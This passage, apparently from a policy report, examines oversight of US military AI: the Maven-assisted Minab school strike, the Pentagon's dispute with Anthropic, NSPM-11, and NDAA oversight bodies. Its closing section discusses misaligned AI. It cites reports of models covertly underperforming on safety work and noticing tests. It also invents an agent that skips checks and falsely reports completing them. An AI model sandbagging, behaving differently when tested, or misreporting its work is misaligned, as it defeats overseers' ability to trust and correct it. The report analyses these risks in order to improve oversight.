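A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been struck. Yet the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by November 26, O'Connor reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). By early December, no American overseer had publicly explained what Maven had contributed.

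### From sensor data to an approved strike

Maven is a decision-support system, so it helps people choose targets but does not fire at them. The work runs roughly as follows:

1. Satellites, drones and other sensors send in data, which joins years of older intelligence records.
2. Maven combines the data and shows possible targets on a digital map.
3. The software ranks the targets and helps staff to match them with weapons.
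4. Intelligence officers check the recommendations, military lawyers can advise, and a commander approves or rejects the strike.
5. Afterward, analysts assess the damage.

Senior officials confirmed that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). People decide at the fourth step, and the value of their decision depends on how much time they have and what they can see.

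Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which runs the war, said AI had cut some work from hours or days to seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), by an Air Force officer, puts the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days. The first day averaged one target about every 86 seconds. Officers had more than 86 seconds to study each target, because many people worked in parallel and the military had prepared target lists before the war, but producing a list faster does not give anyone more time to check it.

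Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, despite a contract dispute between the company and the Pentagon. Reports of Claude's role differ. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. The Decoder, a technology news site, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Both could be describing the same work, since an officer may treat a point of interest as a proposed target. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision but that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the Minab strike (The Next Web). An overseer would therefore have to use the military's own logs to determine Claude's role.

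### Why the school was on the list

The school once shared a compound with a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images from 2013 show a single site, but images from 2016 show a fence between the two and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The military's targeting database still listed the whole site as a base.

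In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site appeared to have become a school and recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database, according to press reports that senators cited in a July letter (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The outdated information came from the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main intelligence agency, according to another letter (Office of Senator Kaine, 2026).

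The military's target-development platform also contained alerts about old intelligence. The New Arab reported that three sources told CNN senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to verify the intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike.

Two warnings existed before the missile launch. The analyst's note never reached the database, and officers saw the alerts but went ahead. Both failures could have happened even if everyone involved had understood the AI.

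### Was Maven at fault?

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Former officials blamed humans for giving Maven outdated data, according to Military Times. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September.

Bloomberg's October investigation described a larger role for AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes it. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven had included the school site among its recommended targets, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but this was his own assessment, not a finding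 of the inquiry.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. People left a wrong record in the database, and Maven apparently turned it into a recommendation. The software may have worked as designed, which would make Palantir's statement true in a narrow sense. But the Pentagon could have asked for a design that keeps a target with an old record off the list until someone has looked at a recent image. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for AI tools with features that prevent such harm, "so they don't get them."

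It is also uncertain whether the school would have been spared without AI. Senator Tim Kaine's letter refers to "preselected lists" and describes the school as one of the verified targets, so staff using older software might have struck it too. In 1999, without AI, US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade partly because military databases had its old address. In Minab, AI most plausibly added speed and an air of reliability, both of which make people less likely to question a target.

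Another theory is that the attack was deliberate. A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that two US cruise missiles hit the school and killed 157 people, including 123 children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of directing an attack at a civilian object. Truthdig's *Release the Minab Report*, an opinion piece, argues that the missiles spared a new clinic in the same complex, so the military either was careless about the school or meant to hit it. But The Public's Radio carried a report that satellite images suggest munitions also struck a clinic there. The public evidence fits a careless mistake better than a plan to kill children, although carelessness can also be unlawful. Just Security notes that the Guards' buildings on the same block were a lawful target. Much therefore depends on what the commanders knew about the school building and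 what they did to find out.

### What the checks had done before the war

Maven probably fell outside Directive 3000.09 because it was decision-support software. The missiles did not need senior review either if people had chosen the target, as the reports suggest. The Pentagon could therefore use a new way of producing targets with an old kind of missile without submitting either to the officials who review autonomous weapons.

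The Department of Defense directive's requirement that a weapon's data sources be open to audit might have helped. Anyone who applied it to Maven would have had reason to ask how old its records were and which intelligence tools it could not read. The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for 2027 would make the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change".

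Evaluators had looked at Maven, but probably not at this weakness. Two inspectors general finished a classified evaluation on February 10, 18 days before the war. Its public summary is about how the agency that supplies Maven's imagery work manages the system. No public test report shows how often Maven recommended a wrong target or how its users treated old records.

Every regional command already used Palantir's Maven system, but it was not a "program of record", a permanent program with stable funding. Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that change in a memo that Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) described on March 21, three weeks after the strike. The change could help overseers because a permanent program is easier to follow through the budget and the usual acquisition reviews, but Feinberg's stated aim was to speed up AI-enabled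 decisions. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's CSET, recommends that the Pentagon's AI office pay for data and evaluation teams at the regional commands. Such a team could have tested Maven with the records Central Command actually used.

The defense committees knew of Maven and had funded it for years, but it is unclear whether they knew how it handled old records. The laws that require the Pentagon to report to them on autonomous weapons do not cover decision-support software such as Maven. Members could have asked for error rates in a closed session, but there is no public sign that they did.

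The civilian-harm specialists had the best chance of preventing the strike, because their job was to look at what surrounds a target. Bloomberg's sources said the specialists did not assess the Minab site, which Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. They could only have advised a commander, but evidence of the school was not hard to find. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that the school had an official website, and that archived copies show it stood next to the Guards' compound.

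### Nine months of inquiries

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| First week of March | Analysts completed two stages of damage assessment, which indicated that the United States was responsible |
| March 11 | A group of senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the school and other civilian casualties |
| March 13 | Hegseth announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command |
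| April | The investigator's findings went to Central Command |
| May | Cooper testified that the investigation was "complex" |
| July 13 | More than two dozen Democratic senators asked for the findings within a week |
| July 24 | Kaine wrote to Hegseth about the preselected target lists |
| October 13 | Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date by October 26 |
| November 26 | The findings were still unreleased |

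The investigation moved fairly fast. The radio station WFMD reported that Central Command appointed a general from outside the command to lead it, which gave the inquiry some distance from the people who had planned the strike. The investigator interviewed those involved and submitted findings in about six weeks, and the long delay came after that.

CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reports that by early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment for Minab. In that stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official said the formal investigation was meant to replace it, because the inquiry needed to be independent of agencies that might have had a role in the strike. That concern is fair, since the Defense Intelligence Agency had reportedly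 supplied the outdated information. But another source told CNN that both reviews could have gone ahead at once. The agency could have looked for other schools or hospitals in old records without judging its own conduct.

Central Command also restricted access to the investigator's interview material. According to CNN's sources, only a handful of officers could see it, although commanders were still launching strikes and could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. Limiting access can protect witnesses and keep them from adjusting their stories, but that does not explain why Central Command could not circulate a short warning about old records without naming anyone.

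Officials gave different reasons for not publishing. One told CNN that the failures went back years and needed more study. In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on November 3. President Trump had said of the strike, "I don't think it was us," so publication would probably contradict him.

Congress had little success in getting the report. The signers of the July letter, including Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, asked for an unclassified version and a plan to prevent a repeat. The Pentagon told reporters only that the investigation was continuing, and the minority party cannot issue a subpoena by itself. According to Truthdig, a bipartisan group of senators tried to use the defense bill to freeze 75 percent of Hegseth's travel budget until he handed over unredacted investigations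 of civilian harm, including the one on Minab. Congress had withheld a quarter of the travel budget the year before, but the larger freeze has no force until the bill becomes law.

The inspector general's work on the war is easier to find when it concerns money. On July 13 the DoW Office of Inspector General (2026) announced an audit of funding commitments for Operation Epic Fury, the military's name for the campaign. The auditors want to find commitments the department could cancel and spend the money elsewhere. The office announced several other projects between July 7 and July 17, none covering targeting, but 11 days is a small sample and a classified review might never appear on the public list. An audit of Maven's role would need operational plans and intelligence, so Hegseth could legally stop it on national-security grounds.

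### A new targeting doctrine

Targeting doctrine is the military's shared guidance on how to choose, check and approve targets. The Pentagon approved a new version in April without announcing it, and Bloomberg revealed the change on June 25, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on SoftwareSeni's company blog. The Pentagon has not released the text.

By this account, the doctrine lets a commander supervise strikes that AI initiates instead of approving each one in advance. The commander watches for civilians and can veto an attack, but may have only seconds to do so. This account may overstate what the doctrine allows, because a doctrine can describe a way of fighting without authorizing any particular weapon for that use, and outsiders cannot check the wording.

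That account is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's assurance to NOTUS in June that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". Both could be true only if some strikes do not count as critical decisions, or if a person who can veto a strike counts as being in the loop.

The new doctrine does not remove the need for senior review under Directive 3000.09, which still counts a weapon as autonomous if a supervisor can only veto its attacks.

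There is no public sign that an inspector general, the director of operational testing or a congressional committee reviewed the doctrine before the Pentagon approved it. The law that requires notice of changes to Directive 3000.09 does not cover doctrine. The Minab findings also reached Central Command that April. Very few officers could read the interviews, so the doctrine's drafters may have finished without learning why the military had bombed a school.

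### Hours, months and publication

Only people and tools inside the military could have stopped the Minab strike in the hours before it. They included the officers who checked the list, the lawyers and civilian-harm specialists who could advise them, the commander who approved the attack, and the alerts about old data. All of these checks depended on the commander being willing to slow down. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind each target, and that this will lead to mistakes.

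The damage assessment took about a week, which was fast enough to protect people later in the campaign if commanders had acted on it. The formal investigation took until April, when the heaviest bombing was over or nearly over. Inspectors general are slower. Their last evaluation of Maven took 17 months, and a new law takes about as long. Voters, independent engineers and most members of Congress can do little until someone publishes the findings, and in this case they have had to rely on leaks.

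Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. That might help an operator notice a bus in the road, but it would not have helped in Minab, where the officers needed a recent image and a few minutes to look at it.

Overseers who work slowly can still influence targeting decisions if they examine the rules and tools beforehand. They could require Maven to hold back any fixed target whose record is more than a year old, allow only a named senior officer to override that hold, and make the system log the reason. This would slow strikes during a war, and commanders could reasonably want an exception for a missile launcher that is about to fire. But a strike on a naval base that has stood in the same place for more than a decade can usually wait for a new photograph. An inspector general could also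 use the log to count how many times officers overrode the hold and how many of those targets turned out to be wrong.

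## Are law and internal policy enough without conditions set by suppliers?

In late 2025 the Department of Defense asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and in March 2026 the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The department holds that the law, its own directives and the chain of command are enough to control military AI.

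Those checks leave large gaps on the two contested uses. No law bans autonomous weapons, and surveillance law does little to restrict how agencies analyze data they buy. But a supplier's conditions are a weak remedy, because the supplier may be unable to check whether the military follows them.

### How the dispute unfolded

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave the department looser terms than it gave commercial customers, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always excluded the two contested uses. In July 2025 the department's AI office signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

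That fall the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform, and the department asked to be allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its remaining restrictions, but not those two. In his January 2026 AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then ordered similar wording in every department contract to buy AI.

Relations worsened after reports that the military had used Claude in the January operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reporting that Anthropic asked about the department's use of Claude, and that officials feared the company might try to limit future missions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that the company had never objected to a particular military operation.

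Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but gave it until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the department's terms. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat it as essential to national security and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits.

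Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Department of Defense had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3. On March 4 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, was still negotiating and told Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

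### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because the department had relied on two different laws.

The California case concerned a law that lets the secretary exclude a supplier if an adversary might sabotage a national security system. Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on March 26 and ruled them unlawful on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, had given it no prior chance to respond and had not shown the kind of risk the law describes. Officials had first warned that the company might switch off or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a model once the military had deployed it, and the government then relied instead on the risk that a future version might be "poisoned".

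The case in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined to pause the designation. Lin's August ruling shows that the government was still complying with her injunction, although the Congressional Research Service described the April decision as undoing it. On September 25, the appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the secretary's job.

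The Washington designation remains in force, so contractors can't use Claude on defense contracts. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

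Neither court had to decide whether the military should use AI for the two contested purposes. Lin also accepted that the department is free to choose another supplier. A final victory for Anthropic would therefore protect companies from punishment for refusing, but the department could still buy the same capability elsewhere.

### The best argument on each side

The Pentagon's best argument for setting the limits itself is that voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. A company's limits can also be impractical in a war, because a commander facing an incoming attack could not wait for a call to the company. Michael told the court that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits.

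Thayer (2026) makes a similar case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an essential supplier creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

Anthropic argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". It also argued that today's models are not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, though Amodei said such weapons might one day be critical to national defense. He told the department that the company based its proposed limits on its knowledge of how its models fail, and offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

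The reliability claim is the better reason to listen to a supplier. An aircraft maker can tell the Air Force how much weight a wing will bear without trying to decide how the war is fought. The surveillance claim is more political, since an AI company has no special authority to decide how much privacy Americans should have.

The Pentagon reportedly said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The limits would then have changed little in practice, and the dispute was mainly about who could set them. But a new secretary or a new war can change the Pentagon's intentions, which is a good reason to want a limit in writing.

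The government's case in court is also hard to reconcile with its confidence in its own checks. Michael's memo described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, but the department did not explain in its record why that testing would miss such biases. If the testing is good enough to make suppliers' limits unnecessary, it should also have offered some protection against a poisoned model.

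### Do existing rules cover the two uses?

The table divides surveillance in two, because the rules for intercepting a phone call are much stricter than those for buying data about the caller.

| Use | Main rules | What they forbid | Who might notice a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous weapons | Directive 3000.09 and the law of war | Fielding a covered weapon without senior review or a waiver; attacks that cannot distinguish civilians from military targets | Reviewers, testers and operators; the defense committees, if the department reports it |
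| Intercepting Americans' communications | The Fourth Amendment and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 | Most targeting of Americans without a court order | The surveillance court, agency lawyers, inspectors general and the intelligence committees |
| Analyzing bought data about Americans | Executive Order 12333 and the department's intelligence rules | Mainly collection or use without an authorized purpose | Agency lawyers, civil-liberties officers and inspectors general |

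The Pentagon is right that its directive on autonomous weapons is detailed. But the directive does not prohibit these weapons, the department can rewrite it, and the people most likely to notice a breach work for the department. The Congressional Research Service wrote in April that the department was not publicly known to be using any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

The rules on interception are the strongest of the three, because an agency usually needs a judge's permission before targeting an American. Even so, the NSA searched phone records improperly for years before the surveillance court found out.

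The Pentagon's case is weakest on purchased data. Suppose an intelligence unit buys phone-app location records for everyone living near a naval base. A few analysts could study a few dozen people, but a language model could combine the records with social media posts and property records to write a profile of every resident. Each record might be lawful to buy, but together they could reveal people's religion, illnesses and friendships.

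In a 2021 memo to Senator Ron Wyden, the Defense Intelligence Agency said it did not need a warrant to buy and use commercial location data. It did require special permission to search the American portion of the data, and had granted this five times in two and a half years. This was a real internal check, but the agency itself gave the approval, and the people in the data would have had no way to know about a search. An inspector general could review the approvals afterward if someone asked for them.

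A supplier would not be much better placed to notice violations. Anthropic's limits were contract terms that the company could not enforce technically. It also could not see the department's prompts, so it would have had to rely on a leak or an official's complaint. An inspector general could still have checked the department's conduct against the written limits, which is useful where no law or directive supplies a rule.

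### The agreements with eight companies

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on February 28, the day after Trump's order against Anthropic. The contract, as quoted in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, forbids using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This restriction may forbid very little, because Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment over the use of force but not a human decision on each target. The contract also cites the directive's testing rules and gives the date of the 2023 version, so those rules might stay in the contract even if the department weakens the directive.

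Criticism of the surveillance terms led to changes within days. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the new wording barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans and specifically covered purchased personal data. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon had affirmed that intelligence agencies would not use the company's services.

OpenAI's clause is arguably stricter than existing law on bought data. The department had therefore accepted a supplier's condition on one of the subjects over which it had just blacklisted Anthropic. It may have found OpenAI's version easier to accept because the clause is tied to "applicable laws". Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal with the Department of Defense* points out that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" leave unclear what happens when a search for foreigners also brings up Americans.

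On May 1 the Department of War announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Its *Classified Networks AI Agreements* says the companies will deploy AI for "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, which handle secret and more highly classified information. The department wants several suppliers so that it doesn't depend on any one of them. This is sensible purchasing, since a sole supplier could raise its prices or fail at a bad moment. It also means one company's refusal will rarely stop the military from doing something unless the others refuse too.

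The announcement did not include the contract terms. In a July letter to Hegseth, Warren (2026) complained that the department had given Congress no details beyond the "lawful" standard, despite earlier requests. She requested the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether any company had received terms that the department had refused Anthropic, and whether OpenAI's February wording still applied. Without the texts, outsiders can't tell whether the other seven companies obtained any limits.

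### Contract termination and secret waivers

NSPM-11, which Trump signed five weeks later, makes it riskier for a supplier to insist on limits. It directs the defense secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly shown a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. This includes their work as subcontractors. Officials can end a contract for default, if the supplier has failed to meet its terms, or for convenience, which requires no fault.

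The order does not mention usage limits. The closest policy forbids any company from being able to "prevent use of" an AI system that the military depends on. A contract term that the company can't enforce arguably doesn't prevent use. But the experts interviewed in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026) agreed that the dispute with Anthropic had shaped the order, so a supplier would be unwise to count on this narrow reading.

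Read literally, the order could also apply to a company whose models are repeatedly unreliable or that helps an agency conduct unlawful surveillance, because both conflict with the same policies. It could therefore support oversight as well as weaken it. But only agency heads can end the contracts, and they may not want to lose a supplier whose model their staff like.

Agency heads can also grant waivers of up to one year when they need a company for national security, for example to test a model or share intelligence about threats. According to Freedberg, a waiver could cover the NSA's reported use of Anthropic's Mythos model, which the company has offered for cybersecurity work. The White House text does not state whether an agency can renew a waiver.

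The agency head must report each waiver in writing within 30 days, but only to the president's assistants for national security and for science and technology. The order does not require anyone to tell Congress, an inspector general or the public. By contrast, the department must notify the defense committees when it waives the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The committees could also ask for the supplier waivers, but they would first need to know that any existed.

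### Where outside experts see improvement

Critics and supporters of NSPM-11 mostly disagree about whether agencies will carry out its promises. Vinh Nguyen, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, approves of its plan to build independent evaluation, standard testing methods and a dedicated test range inside the government. But Nguyen considers the main question from the Anthropic dispute unresolved, which is whether a company, the executive, the courts or Congress should decide which uses are acceptable.

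In the same article, Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 rewrite of Directive 3000.09, sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. He thinks the emphasis on human accountability is a meaningful step if the administration takes it seriously, but doubts that many people trust it to do so. He also asks how the country benefits from losing access to one of its leading AI companies.

Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the order as an important step. Rocco reports in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* that the group's president, Brad Carson, praised the focus on technical talent, secure computing and testing. These measures could help with the shortage of people and equipment for examining AI, but they don't settle what the military may do with a model that passes its tests.

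The Electronic Privacy Information Center is the most critical. It objects to the loss of Biden's framework and to the order's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens". Constitutional and surveillance protections also cover many noncitizens, including permanent residents. A presidential memorandum can't remove those protections, but an agency that copies its wording into a training manual might teach analysts to overlook them.

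The Congressional Research Service, which wrote before NSPM-11 and takes no side, noted that Congress had not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability. The options it listed for Congress included writing Directive 3000.09 into law, requiring more notices about the use of AI models, and refusing to fund particular uses until the technology improves. Members have since introduced several bills along these lines.

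A law would answer the Pentagon's strongest objection, because elected lawmakers would set the limits instead of a company. It would also apply to every supplier's models, which Anthropic's contract could not. For bought data, Congress could require a warrant, or at least a log of every search aimed at Americans, which an inspector general could check without waiting for a complaint.

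## Could these checks detect a misaligned AI system?

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its developers and operators did not intend. It might skip a tedious part of a task and report that it had finished. The existing checks could catch a misaligned system that fails openly, but would probably miss one that passes its tests and then does a small part of its real work badly.

Overseers mostly look for waste, illegality and faulty equipment, which tend to leave evidence. An overpriced contract leaves invoices, an unlawful search leaves a log entry, and a radar that can't detect targets through rain fails on a test range as it would at sea. But a misaligned model may behave well in a test and differently in use, either because the test doesn't resemble the real work or because the model responds to signs that it is being tested.

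OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors had mostly failed to detect it. The UK AI Security Institute found in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that newer Claude models behaved better than an earlier one but also said more often that they were in a test.

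A clean test result is good evidence of how a model will behave in the field only if the model behaves the same way when it is tested. Car regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen programmed its diesel engines to run cleaner during emissions tests. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. Investigators could then look for the cheating in Volkswagen's software, because engineers had written it. An AI model's goals come from training, so investigators can't find them by reading its code.

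### What "steerable" and "controllable" mean in NSPM-11

NSPM-11 requires national-security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House text defines each term, and the definitions come closer to addressing misalignment than most rules for military equipment do.

| Property | Definition, in short | How a misaligned system could seem to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | It performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | It performs well under the conditions of the test |
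| Robustness | It keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Testers vary the data and the weather, but every trial still looks like a test |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behavior to pursue given objectives | Developers trained it toward the right objectives but can't confirm the result |
| Controllability | People can monitor its operation and outcomes, and correct it | People monitor it through its own reports |

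Steerability is the most relevant of the four properties because it concerns a system's objectives as well as its output. But the definition requires only an ability to shape behavior and gives no way to measure success. Nguyen, the former NSA official, considers the standard precise but warns that it is only as good as the means to verify it. NSPM-11 directs agencies to prioritize research on technologies that would give AI these properties, which suggests that the White House does not think the means are complete.

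NSPM-11 also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and fixing any "intentional or unintentional performance degradation" of an AI system. The drafters were probably thinking of attackers and malfunctions, but the words could also describe a model that underperforms because of its own goals. However, the public text uses the term only in the definition, so it creates no duty to look for such incidents or report them, although the classified annex might.

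Two documents due by October 3, 2026 could turn these words into working rules. The first is a joint strategy for AI risk management from the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence and the director of the NSA. It must set basic security practices, and its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems, which are the traditional aims of cybersecurity. A misaligned agent that uses only the files it is allowed to use might not compromise any of these.

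The second document, a set of standard test methods, is more promising. The NSA's director, acting for the secretary of defense, and the director of national intelligence must propose ways to test and verify AI systems and to sustain high-security ones. "Sustainment" normally means keeping equipment working after it enters service, so the methods could include checks on a model in everyday use. The White House also wanted a plan for an AI test range, if there is money for one.

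Neither document seems to have become public by early December, but the order requires White House officials to review both before publication, and the test methods may stay classified. In October the NSA (2026) and other agencies advised organizations on how to prepare for and manage incidents involving "super intelligence", but this advice appears to be separate from the strategy.

### A framework due in 2027 and a committee for future AI

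Congress created two other instruments in the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. AGORA provides their texts in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) and *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025).

| | Model assessment team (Section 1533) | AI Futures Steering Committee (Section 1535) |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Write a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models | Write policy and strategy for AI more advanced than any that exists |
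| Head | Chief digital and AI officer | Deputy secretary of defense and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Other members | AI and information chiefs of the services, commands and Joint Staff; the services' acquisition chiefs; the under secretary for research and engineering | The services' second-ranking officers; under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and budget; the chief digital and AI officer |
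| Start | By June 1, 2026 | By April 1, 2026 |
| Products | Framework by June 1, 2027; the department must assess all major AI systems by January 1, 2028 | Report to the defense committees by January 31, 2027 |
| End | December 31, 2030 | December 31, 2027 |
| Known public output | None | None |

Neither list of members includes the director of operational testing or the under secretary for policy, although the secretary can add other members. Most of the named officials buy, build or use AI, so they will know the systems well, but few are responsible for questioning a system's results.

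The assessment framework must cover performance standards, documentation, testing procedures and how often to validate a model. It must also cover the department's ethical principles for AI, including the one on detecting unintended behavior. The team could therefore include tests for misalignment without new authority from Congress.

In *The NDAA*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) see two weaknesses in the framework. Congress set no minimum level of performance, and the first assessments may come two years after the law passed, while companies release new frontier models many times a year. Given the department's 30-day goal for deploying new models, several generations could enter service before anyone applies the framework to them.

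The definition of a "major" AI system leaves another gap. A system counts only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems used only for research or testing are exempt. These limits keep the work manageable, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems might have few users. For example, a planning agent that serves one general's staff could matter more than a chatbot with 50,000 users.

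The steering committee's job is more relevant to misalignment. It must consider how commanders would keep control of advanced AI and how people could override it by technical or other means. Its work covers "artificial general intelligence", which Lawfare notes the law does not define. The term usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. ARI, an advocacy group, counts the committee among its successes in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*.

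But the committee has no staff or budget of its own and needs to meet only once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues expect that it may meet three or four times before its report is due, and that its busy members may leave the work to subordinates. As of June 30, they had found no public sign that the department had set up the committee. Senator Jim Banks had asked for a briefing in March, but he suggested topics related to competition with China.

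The law requires the deputy secretary to publish the unclassified part of the report, so outsiders should be able to see in early 2027 whether the committee treated loss of control as a practical problem.

The intelligence agencies have a separate rule for public AI models they use in classified settings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), Section 6603 calls for standards for testing nine qualities, including safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. An agency could test trustworthiness by checking whether a model's reports about its own work are true.

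### An agent that skips some of its checks

Suppose a regional command uses an AI agent on its secret network to keep its records of enemy air defenses up to date. The example is invented, but the department does use agents. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, reviews 10 uses of AI, including agentic AI.

Each night the agent receives 400 reports about launchers and radars. It is supposed to compare each report with a second database, correct the record and write a summary for the 12 analysts who use it. For 40 of the reports, it marks the record as checked without opening the second database. Most of those records are right anyway, so only two of the 400 are wrong. In its summary, the agent claims to have checked them all.

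The analysts see the summary and the records every morning, so they have the first chance to notice a problem. If they compare five random records a night with the truth, they have about a 16 percent chance of finding a wrong one within a week. If they instead check whether the agent opened the second database for those five, the chance of catching the agent is over 97 percent. Random checks after the work is finished also give the agent no sign of which records matter.

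The second method needs the database's access log, which shows 360 lookups although the agent claimed 400. Analysts may not have permission to read that log, and they would need a reason to ask for access. A pilot might report that a launcher is not where the map shows it, but the analysts would probably correct the record and move on, because they expect software to make mistakes.

Some parts of the department may not be checking their AI systems at all. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), three of 10 parts of the department in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the output of the system they described. Four had not identified their system's operational risks. The sample is too small to represent the whole department, and the answers date from the summer of 2025.

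**The program office** that runs the agent could normally get both logs. It would have to compare them over many nights, which a cluster of complaints might prompt it to do. But the department's AI strategy rewards usage, so an agent that finishes 400 records every night looks like a success.

Even if the office found the missing lookups, it would struggle to explain them. It can see the agent's work but usually not how the supplier trained the model, unless the contract provides for that. *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), from the news blog Bot Mutiny, reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO that suppliers' proprietary models were not transparent about their data, algorithms or characteristics. The supplier knows the model much better but can't see what happens on a secret network. The office would have to find cleared engineers at the supplier or recreate the problem with unclassified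 data, and the agent might do the work properly in the new setting.

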